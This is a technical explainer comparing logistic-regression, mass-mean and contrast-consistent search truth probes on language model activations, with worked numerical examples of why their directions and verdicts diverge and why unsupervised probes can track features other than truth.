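# Disagreement among logistic-regression, mass-mean and contrast-consistent truth probes

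## What are the three probes and how is each trained?

A truth probe is a small classifier, separate from the language model, that takes the model's internal activations as input and predicts whether the text being processed is true. Researchers record activations while the model processes some text, then train the probe on those recordings without changing the model's weights.

Three methods of training truth probes recur in the literature. Logistic regression (LR) and mass-mean probing (MM) learn from statements that people have labelled true or false. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) learns without labels, from pairs of texts that assert opposite answers. All three are still standard points of comparison. For example, *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) compares them in a study of how truth probes fare when engineers delete part of a model's weights to shrink it. Probes trained on the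 same model by different methods can find different directions, classify the same statement in opposite ways and assign it different probabilities. Some of that disagreement comes from the activations, but much of it comes from the training procedures.

### From a sentence to a score

The statements "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" differ by one word, but the first is true and the second is false. A language model splits each statement into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector at every token position. The vector at a given token position after a given layer is called an activation. In LLaMA3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 numbers. *Truth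 is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) uses activations from layer 12 of this model, where true and false statements are farthest apart relative to the spread within each group.

The token position matters because models of this kind process text from left to right. At the word "Toronto" the model has not yet processed "Canada", so the activation there cannot hold the truth value of the whole claim. To find the positions that do hold it, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt that ended with the Toronto sentence and the words "This statement is:", and stored every activation. Then they ran the Chicago version and swapped in the stored activations one at a time, recording how far each swap moved the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE. The influential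 swaps fell into three groups, and the middle group covered the end of the sentence and its full stop. Marks and Tegmark trained their probes at the full stop, in layer 15. When they used the last word instead, the largest variation in the activations sometimes reflected which word it was, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false.

A linear probe consists of a weight vector w, as long as the activation x, and a single number b, the bias. It computes a score by multiplying each number in the activation by its weight and adding up:

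score = w·x + b

The verdict is "true" if the score is above zero. The probability is the logistic function of the score, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), so scores of −2, 0 and 2 give probabilities of 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88. Three properties of a probe can vary separately. The direction of w determines how the probe ranks statements, the bias determines the cutoff between "false" and "true", and the length of w determines how quickly the probabilities approach 0 and 1.

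### Logistic regression

LR is the textbook method for a two-way classification, and probing researchers used it long before anyone looked for truth. The researcher collects labelled statements, with y = 1 for a true one and y = 0 for a false one, records an activation for each, and lets an optimiser adjust w and b to minimise

L = the average over all statements of −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ], where p = σ(w·x + b)

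If the probe gives the Toronto sentence a probability of 0.9, that sentence adds −log 0.9 ≈ 0.11 to the sum. If it also gives the false Chicago sentence 0.9, that sentence adds −log 0.1 ≈ 2.30. Because confident errors add so much to the sum, the optimiser shifts the weights to remove them.

The dataset of city statements used by Bürger and colleagues has 1,496 entries, while the activations have 4,096 dimensions. When there are more dimensions than statements, some flat boundary will nearly always separate the true statements from the false ones without error, and the optimiser can then keep lowering the loss forever by making w longer. To prevent this, practitioners add a penalty on the length of w. For example, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fix its strength at 0.001 in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. The researcher's choice of penalty therefore partly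 determines how extreme an LR probe's probabilities are.

### Mass-mean probing

MM needs no optimiser. The researcher averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The mass-mean (MM) probe uses the vector θ as its direction and gives the probability as σ(θ·x). Marks and Tegmark first centre the data by subtracting the dataset's mean activation from every activation, and then use no bias. They proposed MM because logistic regression (LR) can tilt away from the direction along which a model represents truth when some other feature overlaps with it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) similarly classifies MM as a "geometry-oriented" method, which assumes a truth direction, and LR as a "statistics-based" one, which only maximises the probability of the observed labels.

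Marks and Tegmark also define a second version, the covariance-corrected mass-mean probe:

p(x) = σ(θ·Σ⁻¹x)

Σ is the within-class covariance. It measures how the activations' dimensions vary together after subtracting the true mean from each true statement's activation and the false mean from each false one's. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ shrinks the weight on dimensions that vary a lot for reasons other than truth. This is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher published in 1936.

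The correction can change how a statement is classified, as an invented example in two dimensions shows. Suppose the true statements have a mean activation of (2, 1) and the false ones (−2, −1), so that θ = (4, 2). A statement with activation (1, −1) scores 4 − 2 = 2, and the MM probe classifies it as true, with a probability of 0.88. Now suppose that within each class the first dimension has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The corrected probe uses the same labels and means, but its direction is (4/4, 2/1) = (1, 2). The same statement then scores 1 − 2 = −1, so its probability of being true falls to 0.27 and the probe classifies it as false.

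The plain MM probability also depends on the units of the activations. In the example above, the average true statement scores 4·2 + 2·1 = 10, which is a probability of 0.99995. Multiplying every activation by ten raises that score to 1,000 without changing how any statement is classified. This rescaling does not affect the corrected score. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance and are equally common, the corrected score is the exact log-odds that the statement is true. Marks and Tegmark prove that, under the same assumptions and with unlimited data, the corrected direction coincides with that of LR.

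A covariance matrix for 4,096-dimensional activations has no ordinary inverse if it is estimated from fewer than 4,096 statements, so an implementation has to use a pseudo-inverse or add a stabilising term. A covariance measured on sentences about cities also may not hold for sentences about Spanish vocabulary. Marks and Tegmark use the covariance-corrected probe only when the test statements come from the training dataset, and the plain probe otherwise. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) omits the corrected version because its test data is built differently from its training data.

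### Contrast-consistent search

LR and MM both need labels from someone who knows the answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted a method for cases where nobody does. They worried that a model trained to imitate people will repeat people's mistakes, and that a model trained to please human raters may produce errors the raters cannot detect. Labels from those same people would not help. They therefore used a property of truth that one can check without knowing any answers: a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and their probabilities should sum to one.

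The procedure runs as follows.

1. Write each question out twice, once with each answer: "Is Toronto in Canada? Yes" and "Is Toronto in Canada? No". This is a contrast pair. One half is true and the other false, and the researcher need not know which.
2. Run the model on both halves and record an activation for each.
3. Normalise the two halves separately. Subtract the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and the mean of all the "No" activations from each "No" activation. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations but consider that step less important.
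4. Apply one linear probe, with the same w and b, to both halves. This gives two probabilities, p⁺ for the "Yes" half and p⁻ for the "No" half.
5. Adjust w and b to minimise the loss below, averaged over all pairs.

The third step is needed because the halves differ most obviously in their final word. Without normalisation, a probe that detected only "Yes" could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question and reach a perfect loss. Subtracting the means removes the constant offset between the two groups.

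The loss has two parts:

consistency loss = [ p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) ]²

confidence loss = [ min(p⁺, p⁻) ]²

If the probe assigns 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, because the two probabilities sum to 1.1 instead of 1. The confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, so the pair contributes 0.05 in total. Both terms are needed, because a probe that always outputs 0.5 has no consistency loss but a confidence loss of 0.25, while one that always outputs 0 has no confidence loss but a consistency loss of 1.

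To answer a question after training, Burns and colleagues average the two available estimates of "Yes":

averaged prediction = ½ [ p⁺ + (1 − p⁻) ]

For the pair above, this average is ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". The average exceeds one half exactly when p⁺ > p⁻. Both probabilities come from the same w and b, so the bias cancels and the condition becomes w·(x⁺ − x⁻) > 0, where x⁺ and x⁻ are the normalised activations. CCS therefore classifies the difference between two activations, whereas LR and MM ordinarily classify a single activation.

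CCS is harder to optimise reliably than LR because its loss has many local minima, so the result depends on the random starting weights. Burns and colleagues train ten times from different starts, for 1,000 passes each, and keep the run with the lowest loss. Mallen and colleagues also use ten restarts. Schouten and colleagues explain that a linear CCS probe is a flat boundary that separates the two halves of each pair and lies equally far from both, and that the length of w alone determines how confident the probabilities look. Once the halves of a pair are equally far from the boundary, a longer w always lowers the confidence loss. Therefore, as with LR on separable data, how extreme a CCS probability is depends partly on when training stopped. Burns and colleagues list the calibration of these probabilities among the improvements still to make.

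### The missing bit

A trained CCS probe sorts questions into two groups, but training doesn't determine which group is "Yes". Swapping the two probabilities in the worked pair, so that "Yes" gets 0.2 and "No" gets 0.9, leaves the loss at 0.05 but changes the averaged prediction to ½ (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15. Likewise, if every pair in a dataset sums exactly to one, reversing the signs of w and b swaps p⁺ and p⁻ in each pair, which leaves the loss unchanged but reverses every verdict.

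When pairs do not sum exactly to one, the original loss does distinguish a probe from its reversal, though for a reason that has nothing to do with truth. Reversing the signs in the worked example gives 0.1 and 0.8, and a loss of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 instead of 0.05. The confidence term looks only at the smaller probability and so favours low values overall. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, call this an unmotivated downward bias and use a symmetrised loss in their experiments. (Their main result, a proof that features unrelated to truth can satisfy the CCS loss equally well, concerns a deeper problem than the sign.)

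So CCS needs one more bit of information, which researchers nearly always take from labels. Burns and colleagues score the test set twice, treating each group in turn as the "true" one, and report the higher accuracy. Mallen and colleagues check the probe on labelled validation data and negate its weights if it ranks false answers above true ones more often than not. Burns and colleagues also describe a way to find the sign without labels, in principle. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them is false, so their conjunction ("A and B") must also be false. The group that contains the conjunction is then the "false" group. This works only if the model evaluates conjunctions reliably.

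Using labels to fix a probe's sign slightly inflates the results, even though it adds only one bit of supervision, compared with the thousands of labels behind an LR probe. If the researcher always picks the sign that scores better on the test set, the reported accuracy cannot fall below 50 per cent, even for a useless probe. Mallen and colleagues cite Fabien Roger's finding that some probes with random weights score well once labels have fixed their sign, so they include random probes as a baseline.

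### Comparing the probes on the same statements

To say that two probes disagree about a statement, one has to give both the statement in the same form and use the same model, layer, token, centring, training data and threshold. Published comparisons often let one or more of these vary. The most common difference is in the input to LR, which researchers have fitted in three different ways.

The simplest way to train the logistic-regression probe is to fit it to single statements, with score w·x. Another option is to fit it to the difference within a contrast pair, with score w·(x⁺ − x⁻). This cancels whatever the two halves share, such as the topic or the length of the question, and gives the probe a decision rule of the same form as that of CCS. A third option is to concatenate the two halves into one vector of double length, which gives the score u·x⁺ + v·x⁻ with separate weight vectors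 u and v. Fitting to the difference is the special case in which v = −u. On a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, a concatenated probe has 8,192 weights. It has no single direction to compare with a CCS direction, so the cosine between the two is undefined without some further choice.

| Study | Input to LR | Source of the activations | Centring or normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | both halves of a pair, concatenated | last token, last layer by default | mean and scale of each half |
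| Farquhar and colleagues | both halves of a pair, concatenated | layer 30 of 80 in the model Chinchilla-70B | mean and standard deviation of each half |
| Marks and Tegmark | single statements | full stop, layer 15 in LLaMA-2-13B | mean of the dataset |
| Mallen and colleagues | single prompts and, separately, concatenated pairs | last prompt token for single prompts, first answer token for pairs; every layer | for CCS, removal of all linear information about the answer word |
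| Schouten and colleagues | difference within a pair | answer token, every layer | mean |

Mallen and colleagues write that CCS is "not directly comparable" to supervised probes on the last prompt token, because it uses different activations. They fine-tuned models to answer wrongly when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correctly when "Alice" did, then trained probes on easy questions in Alice's prompts and tested them on hard questions in Bob's. They scored each probe by the share of the gap it recovered between a floor (a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers) and a ceiling (a probe trained on the true answers). CCS recovered 0.54 on average, while LR recovered 0.68 from single prompts and 0.75 from concatenated pairs. LR's lead over CCS is therefore 0.14 or 0.21, depending on the input format, which is unrelated to either training objective.

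The probes can also differ in their training data. CCS needs contrast pairs, which Marks and Tegmark build by matching each sentence about a city with its negation, such as "The city of Toronto is not in Canada". LR and MM can train on the affirmative sentences alone. If an LR probe is trained that way, any disagreement between it and a CCS probe trained on the pairs may come from the negated sentences. A fair comparison uses an LR or MM probe trained on both kinds of sentence, which Marks and Tegmark also report.

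Centring the data has the same effect as moving the threshold, because subtracting a mean shifts every score by the same amount. Marks and Tegmark centre each dataset on its own mean, and Burns and colleagues normalise each dataset separately when they test a probe on a dataset it wasn't trained on. A statement's score then depends on which other statements are in the test set. If the test set contains only true statements, for example, some must score below zero, because the scores average to zero. This does little harm when test sets are balanced, but two probes with identical directions can still disagree about a borderline statement if they are centred on different means. Bürger and colleagues added a learned bias to MM, which originally had none, to set its threshold and make the comparison with LR fair.

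Schouten and colleagues come closest to evaluating all the probes in the same way. They use the averaged prediction for every probe, including LR and MM, so that each prediction depends on both halves of the pair. They also rescale the probes so that their predictions on a reference set have equal variance. Rescaling makes the probabilities comparable across methods, but it also removes any original difference in their overall confidence. That is acceptable in a study of how probes respond to context, but it would defeat the purpose of a study of the probabilities themselves.

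## Why do logistic regression and mass-mean probing find different directions from the same labels?

The mass-mean direction depends only on the two class means, whereas the logistic regression direction also depends on everything else that varies between statements. If another feature varies along a direction that is not perpendicular to the truth direction, the two methods find different directions. This happens even when the feature is statistically independent of truth, and collecting more data does not remove the difference.

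### How an unrelated feature tilts the LR direction

Marks and Tegmark argue from a simple hypothetical case. A model represents truth along one direction and another feature along a second direction that is not orthogonal to the first. The other feature varies among the statements independently of whether they are true.

In a hypothetical example, the other feature is how famous a city is. Famous and obscure cities appear equally often in true and false statements, so knowing that a city is famous doesn't help predict the label. But because the two directions overlap, more fame also moves an activation along the truth direction. A false statement about Paris can therefore be further along the truth direction than a true statement about a small town.

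Fame does not change the MM direction because the average true statement and the average false one contain the same amount of it, so it cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other. But fame still affects the MM probe's scores and causes errors. LR reduces those errors by tilting its direction until fame has almost no effect on the score. The tilted direction picks up less of the difference between true and false, but far less of the variation in fame. On a plot, the true and false statements form two long strips parallel to the fame direction, with the LR boundary running between them and the MM boundary cutting across both.

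Overlaps like this may be typical. Marks and Tegmark point to the superposition hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent more features than they have dimensions. If so, the features cannot all have perpendicular directions.

### A worked example

Suppose activations have two dimensions, and true and false statements are equally common. True statements have a mean activation of (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), so truth lies along the first dimension. Fame lies along u = (0.6, 0.8), with a standard deviation of 3. There is also some noise, with a variance of 0.25 in every direction, and everything is normally distributed. The within-class covariance is then

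Σ = 9uuᵀ + 0.25I

The first dimension has a variance of 9 × 0.36 + 0.25 = 3.49, the second has a variance of 9 × 0.64 + 0.25 = 6.01, and their covariance is 9 × 0.48 = 4.32.

1. **MM direction.** Subtracting the means gives θ = (2, 0), which is the same direction as (1, 0).
2. **Ideal LR direction.** With unlimited data, LR finds the direction Σ⁻¹θ. The determinant of Σ is 3.49 × 6.01 − 4.32² = 2.3125, so Σ⁻¹θ = (2 / 2.3125) × (6.01, −4.32). Only the direction matters here, so take w = (6.01, −4.32).
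3. **Cosine.** The cosine between (1, 0) and w is 6.01 / √(6.01² + 4.32²) = 0.81, an angle of 36 degrees.
4. **MM accuracy.** Along (1, 0), true statements have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of √3.49 = 1.87. The share that scores above zero is Φ(1 / 1.87) = Φ(0.54) ≈ 70 per cent, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By symmetry, the accuracy on false statements is the same.
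5. **LR accuracy.** Along w, true statements have a mean score of 6.01. Multiplying out gives Σw = (2.3125, 0), so the variance of the score is wᵀΣw = 6.01 × 2.3125 = 13.90 and the standard deviation is 3.73. The accuracy is Φ(6.01 / 3.73) = Φ(1.61) ≈ 95 per cent.
6. **Correlation of the scores.** Within each class, the two scores have a covariance of 2.3125, the first entry of Σw. Dividing by both standard deviations gives 2.3125 / (1.87 × 3.73) ≈ 0.33.
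7. **Disagreement.** For two normal scores with these means and this correlation, both probes are right on 68.0 per cent of statements. LR alone is right on 26.6 per cent and MM alone on 2.4 per cent, so the verdicts differ on 29 per cent. Both are wrong on the remaining 3 per cent.

A cosine of 0.81 looks like fairly close agreement, but it ignores how much the activations vary in each direction. The two directions differ mainly in their response to fame, and fame accounts for most of the variation. The correlation in step 6 takes this into account. It is a covariance-weighted cosine, which weights each dimension by how much the data vary along it. (Over true and false statements together the correlation is higher, about 0.56, because both scores also rise with truth.)

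Without noise, a true statement about a city one standard deviation below average in fame has activation (1, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, −2.4). Its MM score is −0.8, so MM classifies it as false. Its LR score is 6.01 × (−0.8) + 4.32 × 2.4 = 5.56, so LR classifies it as true. The plain MM formula, σ(θ·x), gives a 0.17 probability that the statement is true, while ideal LR gives 0.99.

The second dimension has a mean of zero for both true and false statements, so it can't tell them apart on its own. LR still gives it a weight of −4.32 because it mostly measures fame, and subtracting it removes fame from the first dimension. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* warns of the same effect in brain recordings, where decoders often cancel correlated noise by putting weight on sources with no relevant signal. A large LR weight is therefore poor evidence that a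 dimension represents truth.

### When LR equals the covariance-corrected probe

Step 2 used the equivalence between LR and the covariance-corrected MM probe, which holds for equally common, normally distributed classes with the same covariance Σ. Under those conditions, the log-odds that a statement with activation x is true are

½(x − μ⁻)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ⁻) − ½(x − μ⁺)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ⁺)

Both terms contain ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which cancels. The log-odds are therefore θᵀΣ⁻¹x plus a constant, which is a linear function of the activation x. LR fits a function of this form, and with unlimited data it finds the correct one.

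Marks and Tegmark prove the result by rescaling the activations so that each class has the same spread in every direction. No direction is then noisier than any other, so the best classifier's direction runs straight from one class mean to the other. Converting back to the original coordinates turns that direction into Σ⁻¹θ.

Plain MM would agree with both when the mean difference is an eigenvector of the within-class covariance Σ, meaning that multiplying it by Σ changes only its length. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves that the mean difference and the discriminant direction coincide exactly when this condition holds. It holds, for example, when variance is equal in every direction or when the nuisance features are all perpendicular to truth. In the worked example, multiplying (1, 0) by Σ gives (3.49, 4.32), which points in a different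 direction, so the mean difference and the discriminant direction differ.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) show in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that multiplying the ideal discriminant direction by the covariance of the activations gives the mean difference. They describe the discriminant direction as a filter that extracts a signal from the data, and contrast it with the direction along which the classes actually differ. With unlimited, well-behaved data, the LR and MM directions can therefore each be computed from the other and the covariance, so they are compatible descriptions of where the classes differ.

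### Why the equivalence breaks down in practice

Real datasets are small compared with the number of dimensions. In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) discuss Thomas Cover's result that, when the numbers of dimensions and examples are both large, a flat boundary can almost certainly separate even randomly labelled examples without error if there are more than half as many dimensions as examples. For 4,096-dimensional activations, this applies to any dataset with fewer than about 8,192 statements. The curated datasets of Marks and Tegmark have between 354 and 1,980. Candès and Sur also prove, for normally distributed inputs, that separation becomes easier as the labels depend more strongly on the inputs, so labels that track truth make separation even more likely.

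On separable data, training LR without a penalty makes w ever longer. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that, under gradient descent, the direction of w converges to the maximum-margin separator, which leaves the widest possible gap between the boundary and the nearest training statements. This happens because a correctly classified statement contributes roughly e^(−score) to the loss, so as w grows, the few statements closest to the boundary come to dominate every further update.

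The maximum-margin separator depends on a few borderline statements, whereas Σ⁻¹θ depends on the means and covariance of all the statements, so the two need not match in a small sample. Convergence to the maximum-margin separator is also extremely slow, with the remaining distance shrinking in proportion to 1/log t after t steps. Two researchers who stop training at different times can therefore get different directions. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive optimisers such as Adam change which direction training converges to.

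A penalty on the length of w changes the direction as well. Suppose the researcher adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. At the optimum,

w = (1/λ) × the average of (y − p)x over all statements

If λ is very large, w is tiny and every predicted probability p is close to one half. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the average is then close to ¼(μ⁺ − μ⁻), which points in the MM direction. So as λ increases, the LR direction moves from the maximum-margin separator towards the mean difference.

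The stabilising term in the covariance-corrected probe has a similar effect. Sadeghi and Becker add λ to each variance before inverting the covariance matrix, so the direction becomes (Σ + λI)⁻¹θ. In the worked example, this gives the following directions and accuracies.

| λ | Direction | Angle from MM | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (6.01, −4.32) | 36° | 95% |
| 1 | (7.01, −4.32) | 32° | 93% |
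| 4.75 | (10.76, −4.32) | 22° | 84% |
| 20 | (26.01, −4.32) | 9° | 75% |
| infinite | (1, 0) | 0° | 70% |

The value 4.75 is the average within-class variance per dimension, which Sadeghi and Becker use as their unit for λ.

In the worked example, a penalty only lowers accuracy because the covariance is known exactly. With few statements, the estimated covariance is unreliable and some penalty usually helps. The best strength depends on the data. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) describes an earlier finding that, for two balanced Gaussian clouds, the best penalty was infinitely strong. That makes sense for clouds with equal spread in every direction, where the mean difference is already the ideal direction. In the worked example, an infinitely strong penalty would lower accuracy by 25 percentage points.

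A very small penalty λ on the covariance-corrected probe causes a different problem when there are fewer training statements than dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker show that as λ shrinks to zero, the probe keeps only the part of the mean difference that is orthogonal to every direction in which the training statements vary within their class, instead of approaching Fisher's discriminant. All true training statements then get the same score, as do all false ones. New statements vary in other directions too, so their scores will differ within each class.

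The equivalence fails even with unlimited data if the two classes have different covariances. If false statements are more spread out than true ones, for example, the squared terms in the log-odds no longer cancel, so the ideal boundary is curved and no linear probe can reproduce it. The corrected mass-mean probe uses a single covariance pooled from both classes, while LR finds the flat boundary with the lowest loss, so they generally find different directions.

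The basic pattern still seems to appear in real activations. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares all three probes on Llama-3.1-8B, predicting whether the model will follow the user or the system prompt when their instructions conflict. With plain MM, the largest remaining variation in the activations ran diagonally to the probe's scores, which suggests that the scores had picked up some of it. With the corrected probe and LR, it ran perpendicular. The comparison is only suggestive, because the plots show each probe at a different layer and the concept being probed isn't truth.

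### Does mass-mean probing find the "real" truth direction?

In the worked example, MM recovers the truth direction exactly because fame is uncorrelated with truth in the training data. If true statements score higher on fame on average, subtracting the means no longer cancels fame, and the MM direction includes it. The example therefore doesn't show that MM generally finds the model's real representation of truth while LR finds a distorted one.

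Suppose that true statements in the training set average one unit above the midpoint on fame and false ones average one unit below, while the spread within each class stays the same. The class means become (1.6, 0.8) and (−1.6, −0.8), so the MM direction is (2, 1), 27 degrees from the truth direction. The ideal LR direction hardly changes, from (6.01, −4.32) to (6.16, −4.12).

If we test both probes on statements where the correlation is reversed, so that fame is higher in false statements, the mean true activation is (0.4, −0.8) and its MM score is 2 × 0.4 − 0.8 = 0. MM accuracy therefore falls to 50 per cent, while LR accuracy is still 93 per cent. LR does well because fame varies so much within each class that it predicts the label poorly. If fame varied no more than the other noise, the covariance would be 0.25I, and LR would also find the direction (2, 1).

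The datasets of Marks and Tegmark contain a plausible real case. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models may represent "close association", as between "Beijing" and "China". Sentences about cities that pair closely associated terms are usually true when affirmative and usually false when negated, as in "The city of Beijing is not in China". The correlation between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a sentence reverses in the same way, from 0.85 for the affirmative sentences to −0.63 for the negated ones. A mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative sentences could therefore find a mixture of truth and association.

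Marks and Tegmark address this by training on both kinds of sentence. In the worked example, combining equal numbers of statements from the two opposite datasets brings the average true activation back to (1, 0), and MM recovers the truth direction. But the researcher has to know which feature to balance. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, for instance, that they can't separate truth from common belief using their simple, uncontroversial statements. If every true statement in the training set is commonly believed and every false one is not, the researcher can't tell which of the two features either method has found.

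### What people use each method for

People who want to sort true statements from false ones in data like the training data have a strong reason to prefer LR. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard argument that LR uses every training activation to optimise classification, so it can separate the classes better than the line between their means. From this point of view, LR's tilt away from the truth direction is useful, because a monitoring system that misclassifies 5 per cent of statements is better than one that misclassifies 30 per cent, whatever its weights represent.

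LR can lose this advantage on new data because its correction is fitted to the nuisance features of the training set. Suppose we apply the probes from the worked example to a new topic, where the main nuisance feature has the same spread but lies along (0.6, −0.8) instead of (0.6, 0.8). MM accuracy stays at 70 per cent, but LR accuracy drops from 95 to 61 per cent because the weights that cancelled the old nuisance feature amplify the new one.

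People who want to know what differs inside the model between true and false statements have more reason to use MM. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) build directions from class means, although they had already trained linear probes on the same activations. They explain that a classifier's weights also cancel noise and so generally do not point along the difference between the classes. Separate experiments are needed to determine whether adding the MM direction to the activations changes the model's answers more than adding the LR direction.

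MM directions can also be more reproducible on small samples. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, computed a direction from each half of a set of 60 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages and measured how similar the two directions were, using four models, three languages and two ways of extracting activations. The MM direction was more consistent than the LR direction in all 23 combinations they could test, and clearly so in 17. However, the study was about sentiment, and it used one fixed penalty for LR. A stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap.

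MM can also be used to erase a concept. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Nora Belrose and colleagues that once both classes have the same mean, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. The only single direction whose deletion makes the means equal is the mean difference. In the worked example, deleting (1, 0) leaves only the second dimension, where both means are zero. After deleting the LR direction instead, a new linear probe can still reach 58 per cent accuracy.

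The two methods sometimes find nearly the same direction. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, trained LR on honest and dishonest responses to 50 scenarios and found that its direction closely matched the mean difference at every layer. They still needed LR because its bias gave them a threshold for deciding which activations to change. Either a strong regularization penalty or the small sample could explain the match. The maximum-margin direction is a weighted combination of the training examples nearest the boundary, and with few examples in thousands of dimensions, nearly all of them can be about equally near. Their weights are then almost equal, so the combination is close to the difference between the two means.

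## Why can contrast-consistent search find a feature other than truth?

The CCS loss is low whenever a probe assigns a probability near 1 to one half of each contrast pair and near 0 to the other. A probe for truth does this, but so can probes for many other features, including ones unrelated to the question. CCS tends to find whichever of these features changes the activations most.

### The premise behind CCS

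Burns and colleagues designed CCS around the claim that truth has consistency properties "that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". Many obvious features lack these properties. For example, both halves of "Is Toronto in Canada? Yes/No" mention Canada, so a probe that detected mentions of Canada would give each half a probability near 1, and the two would sum to about 2 instead of 1. The final word differs between the halves, but normalisation removes its constant effect.

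The first results fitted the idea that CCS works because truth is consistent under negation, but they don't show that this is why it worked. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after an adjustment that made each answer equally common. When Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers (UnifiedQA's) fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. A probe that merely predicted the model's next word would have become less accurate too.

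### Any yes/no feature can have a perfect loss

Farquhar and colleagues prove two theorems about the premise. The first concerns any feature h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. They define a probe that outputs p⁺ = h for the "Yes" half and p⁻ = 1 − h for the "No" half.

1. The consistency loss is [ h − (1 − (1 − h)) ]² = [ h − h ]² = 0.
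2. Either h or 1 − h is zero, so the smaller of the two is zero and the confidence loss is zero.
3. The averaged prediction is ½ [ h + (1 − (1 − h)) ] = h.

The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and it answers "Yes" to every question with an even number of letters. (A real probe's outputs can only approach 0 and 1, so its loss can only approach zero.)

The proof works because h depends only on the question, while the probe's output also depends on which half of the contrast pair it is given. The probe gives the "Yes" half a 1 if the number of letters is even, and the "No" half a 1 if it is odd. Truth has the same form, since the "Yes" half is true if Toronto is in Canada and the "No" half is true if it isn't. The loss doesn't specify which fact about the question should determine which half gets the 1.

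The second theorem starts from an existing probe, which need not be perfect. It uses the symmetrised loss, in which the confidence term is the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. For any set of verdicts, we can construct a new probe that keeps the existing probe's outputs wherever they already give the chosen verdict. Everywhere else, the new probe replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. This has three effects on each altered pair.

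- The sum p⁺ + p⁻ − 1 changes sign, so its square, the consistency loss, stays the same.
- The four numbers in the confidence term swap places, so the smallest stays the same.
- The averaged prediction changes from m to 1 − m, which reverses the verdict.

For example, a pair with outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 has a consistency loss of 0.01 and a symmetrised confidence loss of 0.01. After the replacement, the outputs are 0.1 and 0.8 and both losses are still 0.01, but the averaged prediction falls from 0.85 to 0.15. We can choose whether to make the replacement separately for each question. For 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of verdicts, and each has a probe with the same loss as the original. A low loss alone is therefore not evidence that a probe's verdicts are correct.

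### What the theorems leave open

Farquhar and colleagues state that their theorems prove only that there are probes that minimise the contrast-consistent search loss while tracking features other than truth. These probes may not be linear, and training may not find them even if they are. Which probe training finds depends on the prompt, the optimiser and the language model, and nobody has a principled argument that these favour truth.

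Requiring the probe to be linear rules out very little when the training set is small. The weights produce a chosen verdict on one pair if they satisfy two linear equations, w·x⁺ = c and w·x⁻ = −c, where c is positive for "Yes" and negative for "No". With 4,096 weights, one can generally solve these equations for about 2,000 pairs together, then scale up w until the loss is almost zero. Centring the data forces the sizes of the scores to balance but still allows any mixture of "Yes" and "No" verdicts. Fabien Roger has also constructed several different probes on real activations, all with low loss and high accuracy.

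Most of the arbitrary solutions would be useless on new questions. Many would also need very large weights, because they rely on directions along which the activations hardly vary, and gradient descent from a small random start is unlikely to reach such solutions. So in practice, the feature the probe finds depends on which features training favours.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, investigated this by removing one part of the loss at a time. They trained linear probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b from 30 random starts. On statements about cities, the full loss gave 99 per cent accuracy, the confidence loss alone gave 98 per cent, and the consistency loss alone gave 70 per cent. On IMDb film reviews, the figures were 87, 81 and 60 per cent. Most of the accuracy came from the confidence loss, although it is the consistency loss that encodes the logic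 of negation.

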